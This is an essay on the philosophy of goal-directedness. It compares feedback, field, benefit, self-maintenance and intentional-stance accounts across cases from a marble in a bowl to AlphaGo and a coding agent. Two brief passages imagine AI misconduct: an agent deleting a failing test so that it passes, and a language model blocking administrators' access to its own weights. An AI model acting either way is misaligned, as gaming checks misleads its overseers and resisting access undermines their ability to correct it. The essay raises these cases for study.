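# What It Means for a System to Have a Goal

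## The question and the terms it needs

A goal is a state or outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed. People attribute goals to animals, machines and computer programs almost as readily as to one another, and biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all use the term in their theories. They disagree about what makes behaviour directed towards a goal. Some think it depends on how the system works, some on how well attributing goals to the system predicts what it does, and some on what the system represents and cares about.

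### Six cases

Six cases cover most of the points in dispute. The simplest is a marble in a bowl. A marble released anywhere on the side rolls down, overshoots a few times and settles at the bottom. If you flick it, it rolls back there. Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl explain all of this.

A thermostat switches a boiler on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room reaches it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which analyses what it takes to be in control of something, notes that without some such system the room would drift towards the temperature outdoors. It treats the heating as a means by which someone achieves a goal, which leaves open whether the thermostat has a goal of its own.

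The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar in runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* describes how this movement takes the cell up a gradient. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant rises, so its runs in that direction last longer. It tumbles more often when the concentration falls, which shortens the run. The tumbling rate returns to its baseline once the concentration levels off. The cell responds only to changes in concentration and needs no map of where the sugar is.

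*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* repeats an observation by the systems theorist Gerd Sommerhoff that a rat that has learned to reach the food box in a maze will swim there from the entrance if the maze is flooded. The rat must therefore have learned more than a chain of leg movements, but how much more is less certain. When the psychologist Edward Tolman and colleagues blocked the familiar route in an experiment, the rats seemed to choose the most direct of several new paths. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting.

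In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its engineers trained neural networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself, scoring wins above losses. During a match, it searches possible continuations, estimates the chance of winning from each, and plays the move the search rates best.

The last case is a language-model agent with a software task. It receives an instruction such as "fix the bug that makes this test fail", reads the files, edits the code, runs the test, reads the error message and tries something else.

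People don't speak consistently about whether these have goals. An engineer will say that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, then take it back if pressed. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, recalls an electrician who explained that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". People ascribe intent even to automatic doors, according to work that *Selfhood-attribution in a social context* cites. Yet *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* describes several studies in which people at first resisted treating machines as human-like, but became more willing as they thought harder about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) surveyed people on 40 mental capacities and found that describing large language models as companions changed which capacities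 people attributed to them.

Philosophers also disagree. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, thinks we can "readily identify" goal-directed systems. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed, but a pendulum coming to rest and a marble in a bowl are not. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that such judgments reflect a real division in nature. They may only reflect which processes remind us of a person trying to do something.

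### Whether there is a goal, and which one

"Does it have a goal?" combines two questions: whether the system has any goal at all, and which goal it has. We can be unsure of one answer and sure of the other. We may doubt that a thermostat has a goal, but if it has one, it is clearly to keep the room at the set temperature. With a mouse, the uncertainty is often about which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse heading for cheese and ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, cheese now or cheese it can claim now and eat later, or just an end to hunger. The general problem is how much detail to include in the goal. If we write a goal as a list of conditions, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and then add one more, any outcome that meets the longer list also meets the shorter one. Watching the mouse reach such an outcome therefore doesn't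 by itself show which of the two goals it was pursuing.

Winning and winning by the largest possible margin are different goals, and AlphaGo's play helps distinguish them, because it would give up points when safely ahead. For the software agent, the goals "make the test pass" and "repair the program" would produce the same behaviour until the agent discovers that it can delete the test. Failure to reach a goal is little evidence for or against a system having that goal. In an example of Okasha's, a salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up.

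The answers matter for prediction, AI safety and moral status. Knowing a system's goal helps an observer work out what it will probably do when its surroundings change, which is hard to do from its past behavior alone. This is also why AI safety researchers want to detect goals that emerge without anyone having specified them. Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of a worry that a language model might try to block administrators' access to its own weights. It is less clear whether failing to reach a goal is bad for the system, and whether anyone should mind. *Consciousness at sea* cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who sees no reason to think that evaluations must always be felt, since even bacteria approach some things and withdraw from others. If moral status depends on feeling, then having a goal would not be enough for it.

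### Functions, reflexes and habits

Biologists speak of functions far more often than of goals, and the two are easy to confuse. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity or a process. Behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. The behaviour's function is the advantage that led natural selection to preserve it, which Wright took to be a steady oxygen supply and Okasha thinks is more likely the avoidance of predators.

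A reflex, such as the knee jerk, is a fixed response to a trigger. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there. The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied that the knee jerk also comes from such a program, yet intuitively has no goal.

Habits are harder to tell apart from the pursuit of a goal because the two look the same from outside. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal performs a goal-directed action with a representation of the goal in memory and a habit without one, and long practice can turn the first into the second. *Investigating habits* describes the classic test, which is to spoil the reward. Experimenters train an animal to press a lever for food, pair the food with a drug that causes nausea, then return the animal to the lever with no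 food available. Animals with moderate training press less, which suggests that they were pressing to get the food. An animal pressing out of habit should keep pressing as before. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention a version in which researchers move the water in a maze. If the rat needs little retraining to stop visiting the old spot, they take this as evidence of a goal representation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that in research on people, goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter does not spoil the outcome thoroughly enough.

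Animal psychologists who use this test reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from a representation. Mayr and Nagel used the term much more broadly, and would have applied it to an insect flying towards a light. Using two terms is clearer. *Goal-directed behaviour* reaches the same end from different starting points and adjusts to disturbances, whatever the explanation. A *goal representation* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. By these definitions, even the marble's behaviour is goal-directed, but whether the marble has a goal is still an open question.

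### Benefit, value, valence and reward

Suppose a thirsty rat finds water. The water is good for its body, which makes it a *benefit* whether or not anything in the rat registers it. Something in the rat's brain marks water as worth having, and this marking, which can be mistaken, is *value*. *Valence* is the negative character of thirst, which drives the rat away from its present state, and the positive character of the water's taste, which attracts it to the water. Valence may or may not be felt. *Reward* is the drink and the brain signals that follow it, which strengthen whatever the rat did to get the water.

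In a healthy rat with clean water all four point the same way, but experiments, mostly on mice, have separated them. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region involved in learning about rewards. They kept mice from water overnight and then let them drink for five minutes. Some 22% of the neurons fired in time with the licking. About ten minutes after the first sip, when the bottle had been removed, 39% of them fired in a second wave, around the time when water reaches the blood. The team then offered a salt solution that inexperienced mice will drink although it dehydrates them. The neurons still produced the first reward signal, during licking, even though the drink was harmful, but the second wave did not occur.

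The mice came to value a fluid for its benefit to the body only through learning. They developed a preference for one fluid over another purely because it rehydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after each drink. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied sham drinking, in which water passes through the mouth but the body absorbs none. Thirst neurons still went quiet, in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed quiet for tens of minutes. The effect wore off with repeated sham drinking, so the quenching of thirst seems to be a learned prediction of what the water will do. Valence can also be separate from bodily need. When Grove and colleagues switched on thirst neurons in mice that didn't need water, the mice drank voraciously. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports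 that stimulating such neurons is negatively reinforcing, and so possibly creates an unpleasant state that the animal drinks to escape.

Arguments about goals often shift from one of these to another without justifying the step. "Organisms need water, so water has value for them" infers value from benefit, and the salt solution shows how much can go wrong in that inference. "DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo for winning, so AlphaGo values winning" infers value from reward, which would need a separate argument.

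### Terms from machine learning

In machine learning, reward is only a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. In *reinforcement learning* a system acts, its actions earn such numbers, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. What the algorithm adjusts is the *policy*, the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which the system chooses an action in each situation. Abel and Ho set out the standard picture, on which the system's goal is to make its expected total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less:

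*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps counts for 8.1. Engineers call the expected total from a given position its "value", and AlphaGo computes an estimate of this sort for board positions. Whether that number is value in the sense that applies to the rat is a matter of dispute.

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. The numbers matter only through the choices they imply, so doubling them all and adding five to each changes no choice, including choices between gambles. Reward, by contrast, is given during training, and a finished policy can run without it.

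A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces prose or computer code. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of text, then commonly use reinforcement learning to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools, so that some of what it writes runs as commands and the results come back as further text.

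Training sets a network's weights. The network's *internal activations* are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, and they differ from input to input. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the activations, such as whether a passage describes a success or a failure. A probe can work even if the network doesn't use that information. In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers, to the activations and see how the network's behaviour changes.

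### Three positions

On one view, a system has a goal because of how it works, whether or not anyone notices. Defenders of this view have looked for the feature that gives a system its goal in cybernetics (the science of feedback and control) and in the organisation of living things.

On a rival view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it explains and predicts its behaviour well. The best-known version is Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do.

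The remaining view is that a system has a goal only if it internally represents some outcome and values that outcome. This is close to evaluative accounts of desire, which hold that wanting something is partly representing it as good.

Dennett ties goals to explanation, but he does not think that an observer who attributes a goal is making it up. Anyone can adopt the intentional stance, but the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective". Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, and it fails however sincerely someone applies it. The intentional stance works in chess. A typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and a player who assumes that the opponent wants to win can concentrate on those. The same assumption served AlphaGo's opponents, who would have predicted its moves very badly if they had assumed that it wanted to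 lose.

Rajcic and Søgaard sound more sceptical, concluding that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. But the observer does not decide how well a model fits. Ties are harder to deal with. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may do about equally well and better than any others, and that in some cases there is then no fact about exactly which desires the person has. If that holds for people, it could also hold for the mouse and the software agent, so a system may sometimes clearly have a goal even though there is no fact about exactly which goal it has.

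## Goals as facts of nature

Woodpeckers were hunting for grubs long before anyone existed to describe them. If they had goals then, goals don't depend on observers, and something about a woodpecker must distinguish it from a pendulum. Some people who believe this look for the difference in how a system controls its movements, and others in whether its behaviour benefits anything.

### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that act to close a gap between how things are and some other state.

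Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They classified behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as heading for a final condition, such as contact between a torpedo and a ship. They conceded that this wording is vague, and made the idea more precise with negative feedback, in which the object receives signals that vary with its distance from the goal and correct its course.

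"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls some machines intrinsically purposeful, such as a torpedo that homes in on its target. A clock isn't purposeful in this sense because, although somebody designed it for a purpose, its hands aren't moving toward any final position. A gun isn't either, since people can fire it at a target or at random.

This account explains one way that purposeful behaviour goes wrong. Suppose a machine chases a moving light and overshoots. The error signal turns it back, it overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The account also removes the old worry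 that goals would have to act backwards in time, since the torpedo turns in response to its current error.

It is less clear that purpose requires feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is over too quickly for the snake to correct it. The 1943 paper suggests that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback, but then classifies this strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback.

### Plasticity and persistence

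Ernest Nagel defines goal-directed behaviour by two marks, which he calls *plasticity* and *persistence*. Plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence is adjusting to disturbances. The definition doesn't depend on any particular mechanism.

Tugby sets out the definition in *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of goals. It applies to a system and a state, *G*, that might be the system's goal. The condition of some of the system's parts affects whether it is in *G*. Some changes in one of these parts would take the system out of *G* if the others stayed as they were. The system is directed towards *G* if, when such changes happen, its parts adjust so that it stays in *G* or returns to it.

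Nagel applied this to the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. In Bedau's summary of the example, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. We can write the change in the share of water, *w*, as

change in *w* = *d* + *m*(*w*) − *k*(*w*)

where *d* is what drinking adds or sweating takes away, *m* is the rate at which the muscles release water, and *k* is the rate at which the kidneys remove it. As *w* rises, *k* goes up and *m* goes down, and the two are equal at 90%. If the animal drinks and *w* climbs to, say, 92%, the kidneys remove more than the muscles release, and *w* falls. If the animal sweats and *w* drops to 88%, the muscles release more than the kidneys remove, and *w* rises. So the system gets to 90% from above and from below, which is plasticity. A second drink during the recovery delays the return but doesn't prevent it,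 which is persistence.

Both properties come in degrees. Every such system can compensate for disturbances only up to a limit, and Nagel held that the wider the range it can handle, the more goal-directed it is. The definition doesn't mention aims or purposes. Nagel concluded that an explanation in terms of goals differs from an ordinary causal one only in emphasizing where a process ends up rather than what set it off.

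A definition of this kind has trouble with systems that fail to reach their goals. A homing missile that follows a decoy never reaches its target, yet the target was its goal. The natural reply is that the missile *would* have reached the target without the decoy. Tugby tests this reply on a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. We want to say that the dog would have left if the door had opened. But suppose that it is freezing outside, and that the dog would have felt the cold and stayed in, although getting out was its goal. Adding "provided that its goal didn't change" would use the concept we are trying to define. Tugby suspects that the only solution is to accept directed powers as basic features of the world.

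The difficulty is worst for animals, which have many goals and can switch between them. The kidneys and muscles have no other goals to switch to, so we can say what they would do without mentioning goals.

### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl satisfies Nagel's definition too. If the bowl is shallow, the force pulling the marble back is roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, so a larger departure produces a stronger correction, as with the kidneys. A pendulum slowing to a stop behaves the same way. Nagel admitted that almost any process that restores an equilibrium would qualify, and that a concept that applied to nearly everything would be superfluous.

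Tugby wonders why we shouldn't accept that the marble is goal-directed, though to a low degree because it recovers only from disturbances that leave it inside the bowl. Bedau rejects this partly because it offends common sense and partly because it misdescribes broken systems. If a disease made the kidneys and muscles hold the blood at 80% water, the system would be successfully pursuing 80% by Nagel's tests, but we want to say that it is failing to keep the blood at 90%. This second reason is better because it doesn't depend on intuitions about marbles. Adding a requirement that somebody care where the system ends up doesn't help either, because caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

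The remaining option is to add a condition that the marble fails. Nagel required that the variables governing the system be independent of one another, so that the value of one doesn't fix the value of another. Bedau considers several readings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

Perhaps a system needs at least two independent variables to have a goal. The marble and the ideal pendulum don't have them, but a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band does. The band's length changes with temperature, so both temperature and gravity affect the swing. A pendulum that hangs from a drifting balloon also has them, because gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Most real pendulums would meet this condition, since air resistance and other things affect them.

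Requiring two independent forces that restore the goal state, as the kidneys and muscles do, would still count some pendulums as having goals. If a magnet sits under a pendulum with a steel bob, gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to its resting place. Requiring the two forces to coordinate with each other would rule out the pendulum, but it would also rule out the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.

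Nagel also appealed to the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by controlling the flow of steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. The balance between disturbance and correction therefore depends on how someone put the parts together as well as on the laws of nature. But the same is true of the marble, which no longer returns if the bowl is shattered.

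The last repair requires a goal-directed system to be complex, on the grounds that the marble's return is too simple and direct to count. Bedau responds that a pendulum with a very complex setup is still just a pendulum, with no goal. In Bedau's example, the pendulum hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a second pendulum is attached to the first.

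These examples show that more forces and more complicated causes don't add up to a goal. They are less convincing against accounts based on feedback, because none of the pendulums has a part that measures how far the bob is from its resting place and uses the measurement to control a separate supply of energy. Tugby points out that requiring negative feedback would exclude both the pendulum and the marble. In the 1943 classification, a flicked marble's behaviour is passive, and only active behaviour can count as purposeful. If we gave a pendulum a sensor and a motor that drove it back to the centre, many people would say that it was trying to stay there. Wiener and Rosenblueth themselves were less strict, and by 1950 they were citing a magnetic compass as a goal-directed system.

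### Direction by a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea has revived the systems view with a different account of what directs a system. *Teleology* proposes that all goal-directed systems consist of something that moves inside a larger field. The torpedo moves through the sound that spreads from a ship, and a migrating cell in an embryo moves through a chemical gradient. The field is present wherever the torpedo or the cell starts, which explains plasticity, and wherever it strays, which explains persistence. The direction comes from this spatially large field, though it looks like a pull from the future. *Teleology*'s examples are mostly biological, but *Field goals* applies the theory to a sunflower that follows the sun and a self-driving car that follows satellite signals.

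McShea doesn't think that being inside something larger is enough to give a thing a goal. If you move a helium balloon three centimetres to the left, its atoms move the same distance on average, although any one atom may have gone right, but the atoms don't have goals on his view. He says that a goal-directed system needs a delicate balance between direction from above and freedom to wander, since something that never strayed would have nothing to recover from. He also speculates that human wants are fields within the brain. A want to reach the post office would keep directing someone who stopped to pick up a newspaper, took a phone call and drove round a closed road. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) distinguishes goal-directedness, which comes from fields outside the system, from self-directedness. It treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on how many fields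 are inside the agent and how deeply they are nested.

*E. coli* suits this theory well, because it travels towards the sugar in a sugar gradient and has no overall direction in an even concentration. But a dead bacterium wouldn't travel towards the sugar, so a good deal of the explanation must lie in the living cell's machinery. The theory also doesn't account well for mistakes. When a torpedo follows a decoy, the field is the decoy's sound, which guides it perfectly well, and nothing in that field makes the ship the real goal. A marble sits in a gravitational field too, so defenders of the theory have to accept that it is slightly goal-directed or explain why it isn't.

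Other critics question the theory's foundations. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) presents field theory as an artefact model, which treats organisms as by-products of their relations to fields. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, points to a remark in an earlier paper by McShea that goal-directedness depends on the *perceived* complexity of a system. If that is right, which systems have goals depends partly on us, and the theory no longer supports the view that goals exist without observers.

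### Benefit

Bedau thinks that looking for a better description of the causes was a mistake from the start. He thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom has no value for anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, a governor is good for the people who use the engine, and temperature control is good for the mammal. He uses "value" to mean what we have been calling benefit, since he doesn't require the system to represent or feel anything.

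He tests this by adding a benefit without changing the marble or the bowl. In one imagined case, an animal has an organ that consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as it did before, but now its behaviour has a function and contributes to a goal, either the animal's or the people's.

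A defender of the systems view could reply that the marble differs now because it is part of a larger and more complex system. Bedau answers that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal. This is a good answer to the appeal to complexity, but a weaker one to an appeal to feedback, which the balancing animal presumably has and the solar system doesn't. The organ and the instrument show that the marble's own motion doesn't settle whether it serves a goal, but they leave open whether the workings of the larger system could.

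Benefit alone can't explain what it is to have a goal. Rain benefits a plant without trying to water it. Some goals also bring the animal no benefit. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) mention self-sacrifice in *Mistakes in action*, though they add that it might serve a colony's survival. The thirsty mice that drank salt solution sought something that dehydrated them. Bedau claims only that benefit is part of what the marble lacks, and that it typically plays a central role in goal-directed systems. A full account would have to combine benefit with something like plasticity and persistence, and allow for behaviour that is usually but not always beneficial.

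Bedau's account also has to say which things can benefit. For *X* to be good for *Y*, *Y* must have interests of its own, independent of what anyone else wants from it, and *X* must promote or be part of those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also vanishes without water, but water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests. That seems right, but Bedau acknowledges that explaining why would require a theory of value, and he doesn't supply one.

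### Benefit from self-maintenance

The organisational view holds that a living thing has interests because it keeps itself going. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat whirlpools as simple structures that persist on a flow of energy. Living things do too, but they also make their own parts and often their own boundary, such as a cell membrane. The parts depend on one another. The liver and lungs can keep working only if the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate, and the heart can do so only if they work. On this view, the body's present organisation sets the standard by which a heart can do badly, whatever the body's evolutionary history.

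Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, turn self-maintenance into a test. The test is to move something to a different place in its normal environment and see how it fares. A bacterium moved to another part of its pond will be fine, as will most plants and animals, and a hive of honey bees, which beekeepers move all the time. A heart placed at random in the body will die, and a human gene put in the wrong part of a cell won't get copied. So hearts and genes are poor candidates for having goals, though it is useful to say the heart is for pumping blood.

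A retrotransposon is a stretch of DNA that can copy itself to other places in the genome. Some retrotransposons encode all the enzymes they need to do this, and they pass the test. Others rely on enzymes that their neighbours encode, so they pass only when those neighbours are present. The result therefore depends heavily on which environment we treat as normal, and Bourrat and Barron accept that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They are also slightly inconsistent about reproduction. At one point something needs only the ability to maintain itself to be a candidate, but their summary for busy biologists adds the ability to reproduce. A mule can maintain itself but can't reproduce, so it would be a candidate only under the first version.

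Passing makes something only a *candidate* for having goals, and the test considers just survival and reproduction. It won't tell us whether a cheetah's goal at this moment is to catch the gazelle or to have cubs. Barandiaran and Rama try to connect survival to particular actions. Like some earlier theorists, they picture a goal as an *attractor*, a state towards which a system tends to move, as the marble moves to the bottom of the bowl. But they see that this can't be enough. If every state in which a system ends up were its goal, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also lose their pull once we have reached them, unlike the bottom of the bowl. They therefore set three requirements for an action to have a goal:

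1. **Initiation.** The goal must shape the action from the start. If you are out walking and come across a 50-euro note, finding it wasn't the goal of your walk. It *is* the goal when you bend down to pick it up.
2. **Modulatory execution.** The agent must be able to adjust in relation to the goal. It makes small corrections, such as keeping its footing on loose stones, and it can change its approach altogether, as when you find the road to the shop closed and go another way.
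3. **Termination.** How the action ends must matter to what happens next. After success the agent moves on to something else. After failure it adjusts its method, tries a different one, or gives up and pursues another goal that makes sense in the light of the failure. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same programme forever does none of these.

The requirements apply to what the agent is disposed to do, so it needn't meet an obstacle. They also allow for mistakes, such as a well-known one that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, and after a few seconds' delay the baby reaches for A again. Babies who stand up for the B trials do much better than those who sit. Barandiaran and Rama think that the baby has the right goal and that its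 practised reach towards A no longer fits that goal. On the attractor idea alone, the baby would have to count as aiming for the empty place.

Hill and colleagues also make error central, but they look for it well below the level of whole animals. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clotting after an injury, cannot detect the injury as such. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein to which blood is reliably exposed when a vessel is damaged. Because the marker is not the injury itself, platelets can respond at the wrong time and block an artery. Hill and colleagues want to describe goal-directed activity without assuming that the system *has* a goal. That is sensible for biologists studying mechanisms, but it means that even a clear standard of success and failure may not settle whether the system has one.

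### Whether "good for" already contains the goal

Any account that explains goals in terms of benefit may be circular. Suppose that water is good for a plant because it helps the plant flourish. If flourishing just means growing in the way the plant's development is directed, we have used the plant's goal to explain what is good for it, when the good was supposed to explain the goal.

Bedau replies that only some theories of value define goodness in this way, and that we can choose another. He adds that even if the two ideas did depend on each other, the theory could still be informative, because many useful concepts come in packages that we have to accept or reject as a whole. This is a reasonable defence of the theory's coherence, but it gives little help with a disputed case. If we don't know whether a software agent has goals, we probably don't know whether it has interests either, and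 defining each by the other won't settle either question.

Self-maintenance does break the circle, because we can find out whether a cell rebuilds its own membrane before we have decided anything about its goals. But the fact that the cell would fall apart without sugar shows that sugar is good for it only if we assume that falling apart is bad for it. Bedau's whirlpool was meant to show that needing something in order to persist isn't enough to make that thing good for a system. The organisational theorist can reply that a cell's parts produce one another and a whirlpool's don't. This is a large difference, but it is harder to see why it should make something capable of doing well or badly. Someone who already thinks that living things have interests will find that self-maintenance explains which things have them, but the account probably won't persuade anyone who doubts that bacteria have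 interests at all.

### Borrowed goals

Most philosophers distinguish the purposes of organisms from those of artefacts. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the modern form of this distinction to Immanuel Kant. A knife gets its purpose from the person who made or uses it, whereas an organism organises itself, and each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others. Nahas argues that the cybernetics of the 1940s was wrong to model organisms on machines, because we can't understand what an artefact is for without first understanding the agents whose goals it serves.

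If this is right, a thermostat has only a borrowed goal. Bedau's account has the same implication, since a steam engine's steady speed benefits the people who use it and not the engine. Rosenblueth and colleagues disagreed, with some justification, since the torpedo does correct its course towards the sound and would still do so if everyone who built it were dead. Wiener and Rosenblueth later added that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. Tugby illustrates this with a complex weapon that ends up persistently killing people it was never meant to kill. If those people include its owners, the weapon serves nobody's goal, so the goal it seems to have can't be borrowed from anyone. A defender of the benefit view has to say that the weapon is malfunctioning and isn't pursuing anyone, even though its victims would predict its movements better by assuming that it was pursuing them.

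Being made by someone doesn't by itself prevent a system, such as a machine, from having goals of its own. Nguyen imagines a biologist, Alice, who builds a simple living cell from scratch. She confuses two of its parts and thinks the one that takes in energy is there to store information, but she still assembles the cell correctly. Whatever Alice intended, it seems clear that the part's biological function is to take in energy, because the cell would die without it.

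I think the dispute about artefacts is easier to settle if we separate direction from benefit. People who say that a torpedo's goal is its own are thinking of which way it steers, which is a fact about the torpedo. Those who say that the goal is borrowed are usually thinking of whether steering that way does anyone any good, which is a fact about other people.

### No purposes in physics

Physicists describe the world without mentioning goals, and some people conclude that there aren't any. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod held that science has to assume the universe has no plan or intention. He also recognised that organisms seem to have purposes, and he saw this as a contradiction that biology had to face.

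Bourrat and Barron answer by distinguishing two kinds of teleology, the explanation of things by their ends. Strong teleology would involve events that only goals could explain, even in principle, and they agree that it has no place in science. Weak teleology requires only that some systems maintain themselves. Physics and chemistry could in principle account for all of it, but a living organism would still differ from a soup of the same chemicals because it keeps itself in existence. Bedau makes a similar point about benefit. Botanists can find out whether a plant is healthy by examining it, and nobody thinks that health is unreal because physicists don't use the word.

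This seems to me a good answer to the claim that goals would have to be something beyond physics, but it leaves a problem. If having a goal is just having a certain physical organisation, we need to specify which organisation counts, and physics doesn't determine which. Feedback, a surrounding field and self-maintenance are all real. The accounts give the same physical description of the marble and the thermostat but still differ on whether they have goals. Someone who thinks goals are only descriptions would expect this disagreement.

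### The six cases

All six systems have at least some plasticity and persistence, which is why Nagel needed a further condition. The later accounts separate the systems as follows.

| | Feedback | Surrounding field | Benefit | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Slightly, if at all | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Slightly | Borrowed from its users | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Candidate |
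| Rat in a maze | Yes | Yes, if its wants are fields | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo | Yes, with some stretching | Unclear | Borrowed from its users | No |
| Software agent | Yes | Unclear | Borrowed from its users | No |

Defenders of self-maintenance disagree about the bacterium. It easily passes Bourrat and Barron's relocation test. But Barandiaran and Rama focus on actions that belong to a web of habits, and they think such webs were made possible by nervous systems and muscles, which a bacterium lacks. On their view, a bacterium can do well or badly as a living thing, but it is doubtful whether swimming towards sugar is an action with a goal. Their view has no such difficulty with the rat, which sets off for the food, swims if the maze is flooded, and does something else once it has eaten.

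AlphaGo is awkward for the feedback account because a win that hasn't happened yet sends no signals. The program has only its own estimate of how likely it is to win, so that estimate has to replace the signal from the goal. This brings the account somewhat closer to the view that a goal requires an internal representation. It is also hard to say what field surrounds a program that is choosing a move. We could call its estimates an internal field, as McShea does with human wants, but such a field is not spatially large in any obvious sense.

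The software agent comes close to meeting the three requirements for an action. The instruction to fix the bug shapes what it does from the beginning. It corrects small errors and tries another approach when the first one fails. It stops when the test passes, and if nothing works, it may report that it couldn't find a solution. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that it has goals. They say in their discussion of robots that a robot that halts at the end of a task may be indifferent to having completed it, because its own continued existence as an agent is not at stake. So how the software agent fixes the bug would hardly affect their verdict, which would depend almost entirely on whether a system must maintain itself in order to have goals.

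## Goals as attributions that explain and predict

Long before anyone knew about feedback or cell membranes, people could predict what a woodpecker or a neighbour would do by asking what the creature was after and what it knew. Dennett, who first set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), thinks that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way. On his view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it, along with some beliefs, lets us reliably predict what it does. Feedback or self-maintenance may explain why the method works on a particular system, but having a goal doesn't consist in either.

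### Three ways to predict

Dennett compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when predicting that a pot will burn if it stays on the stove. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed. It lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails, and only the physical stance can predict what the clock will do.

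The *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent, and Dennett gives some rules for working out what such an agent ought to believe and want. The interpreter begins by assuming that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The interpreter also assumes that the agent wants the usual things, such as food, comfort and survival, and whatever it thinks is good for it. False beliefs and self-destructive desires require a special explanation of how the agent acquired them.

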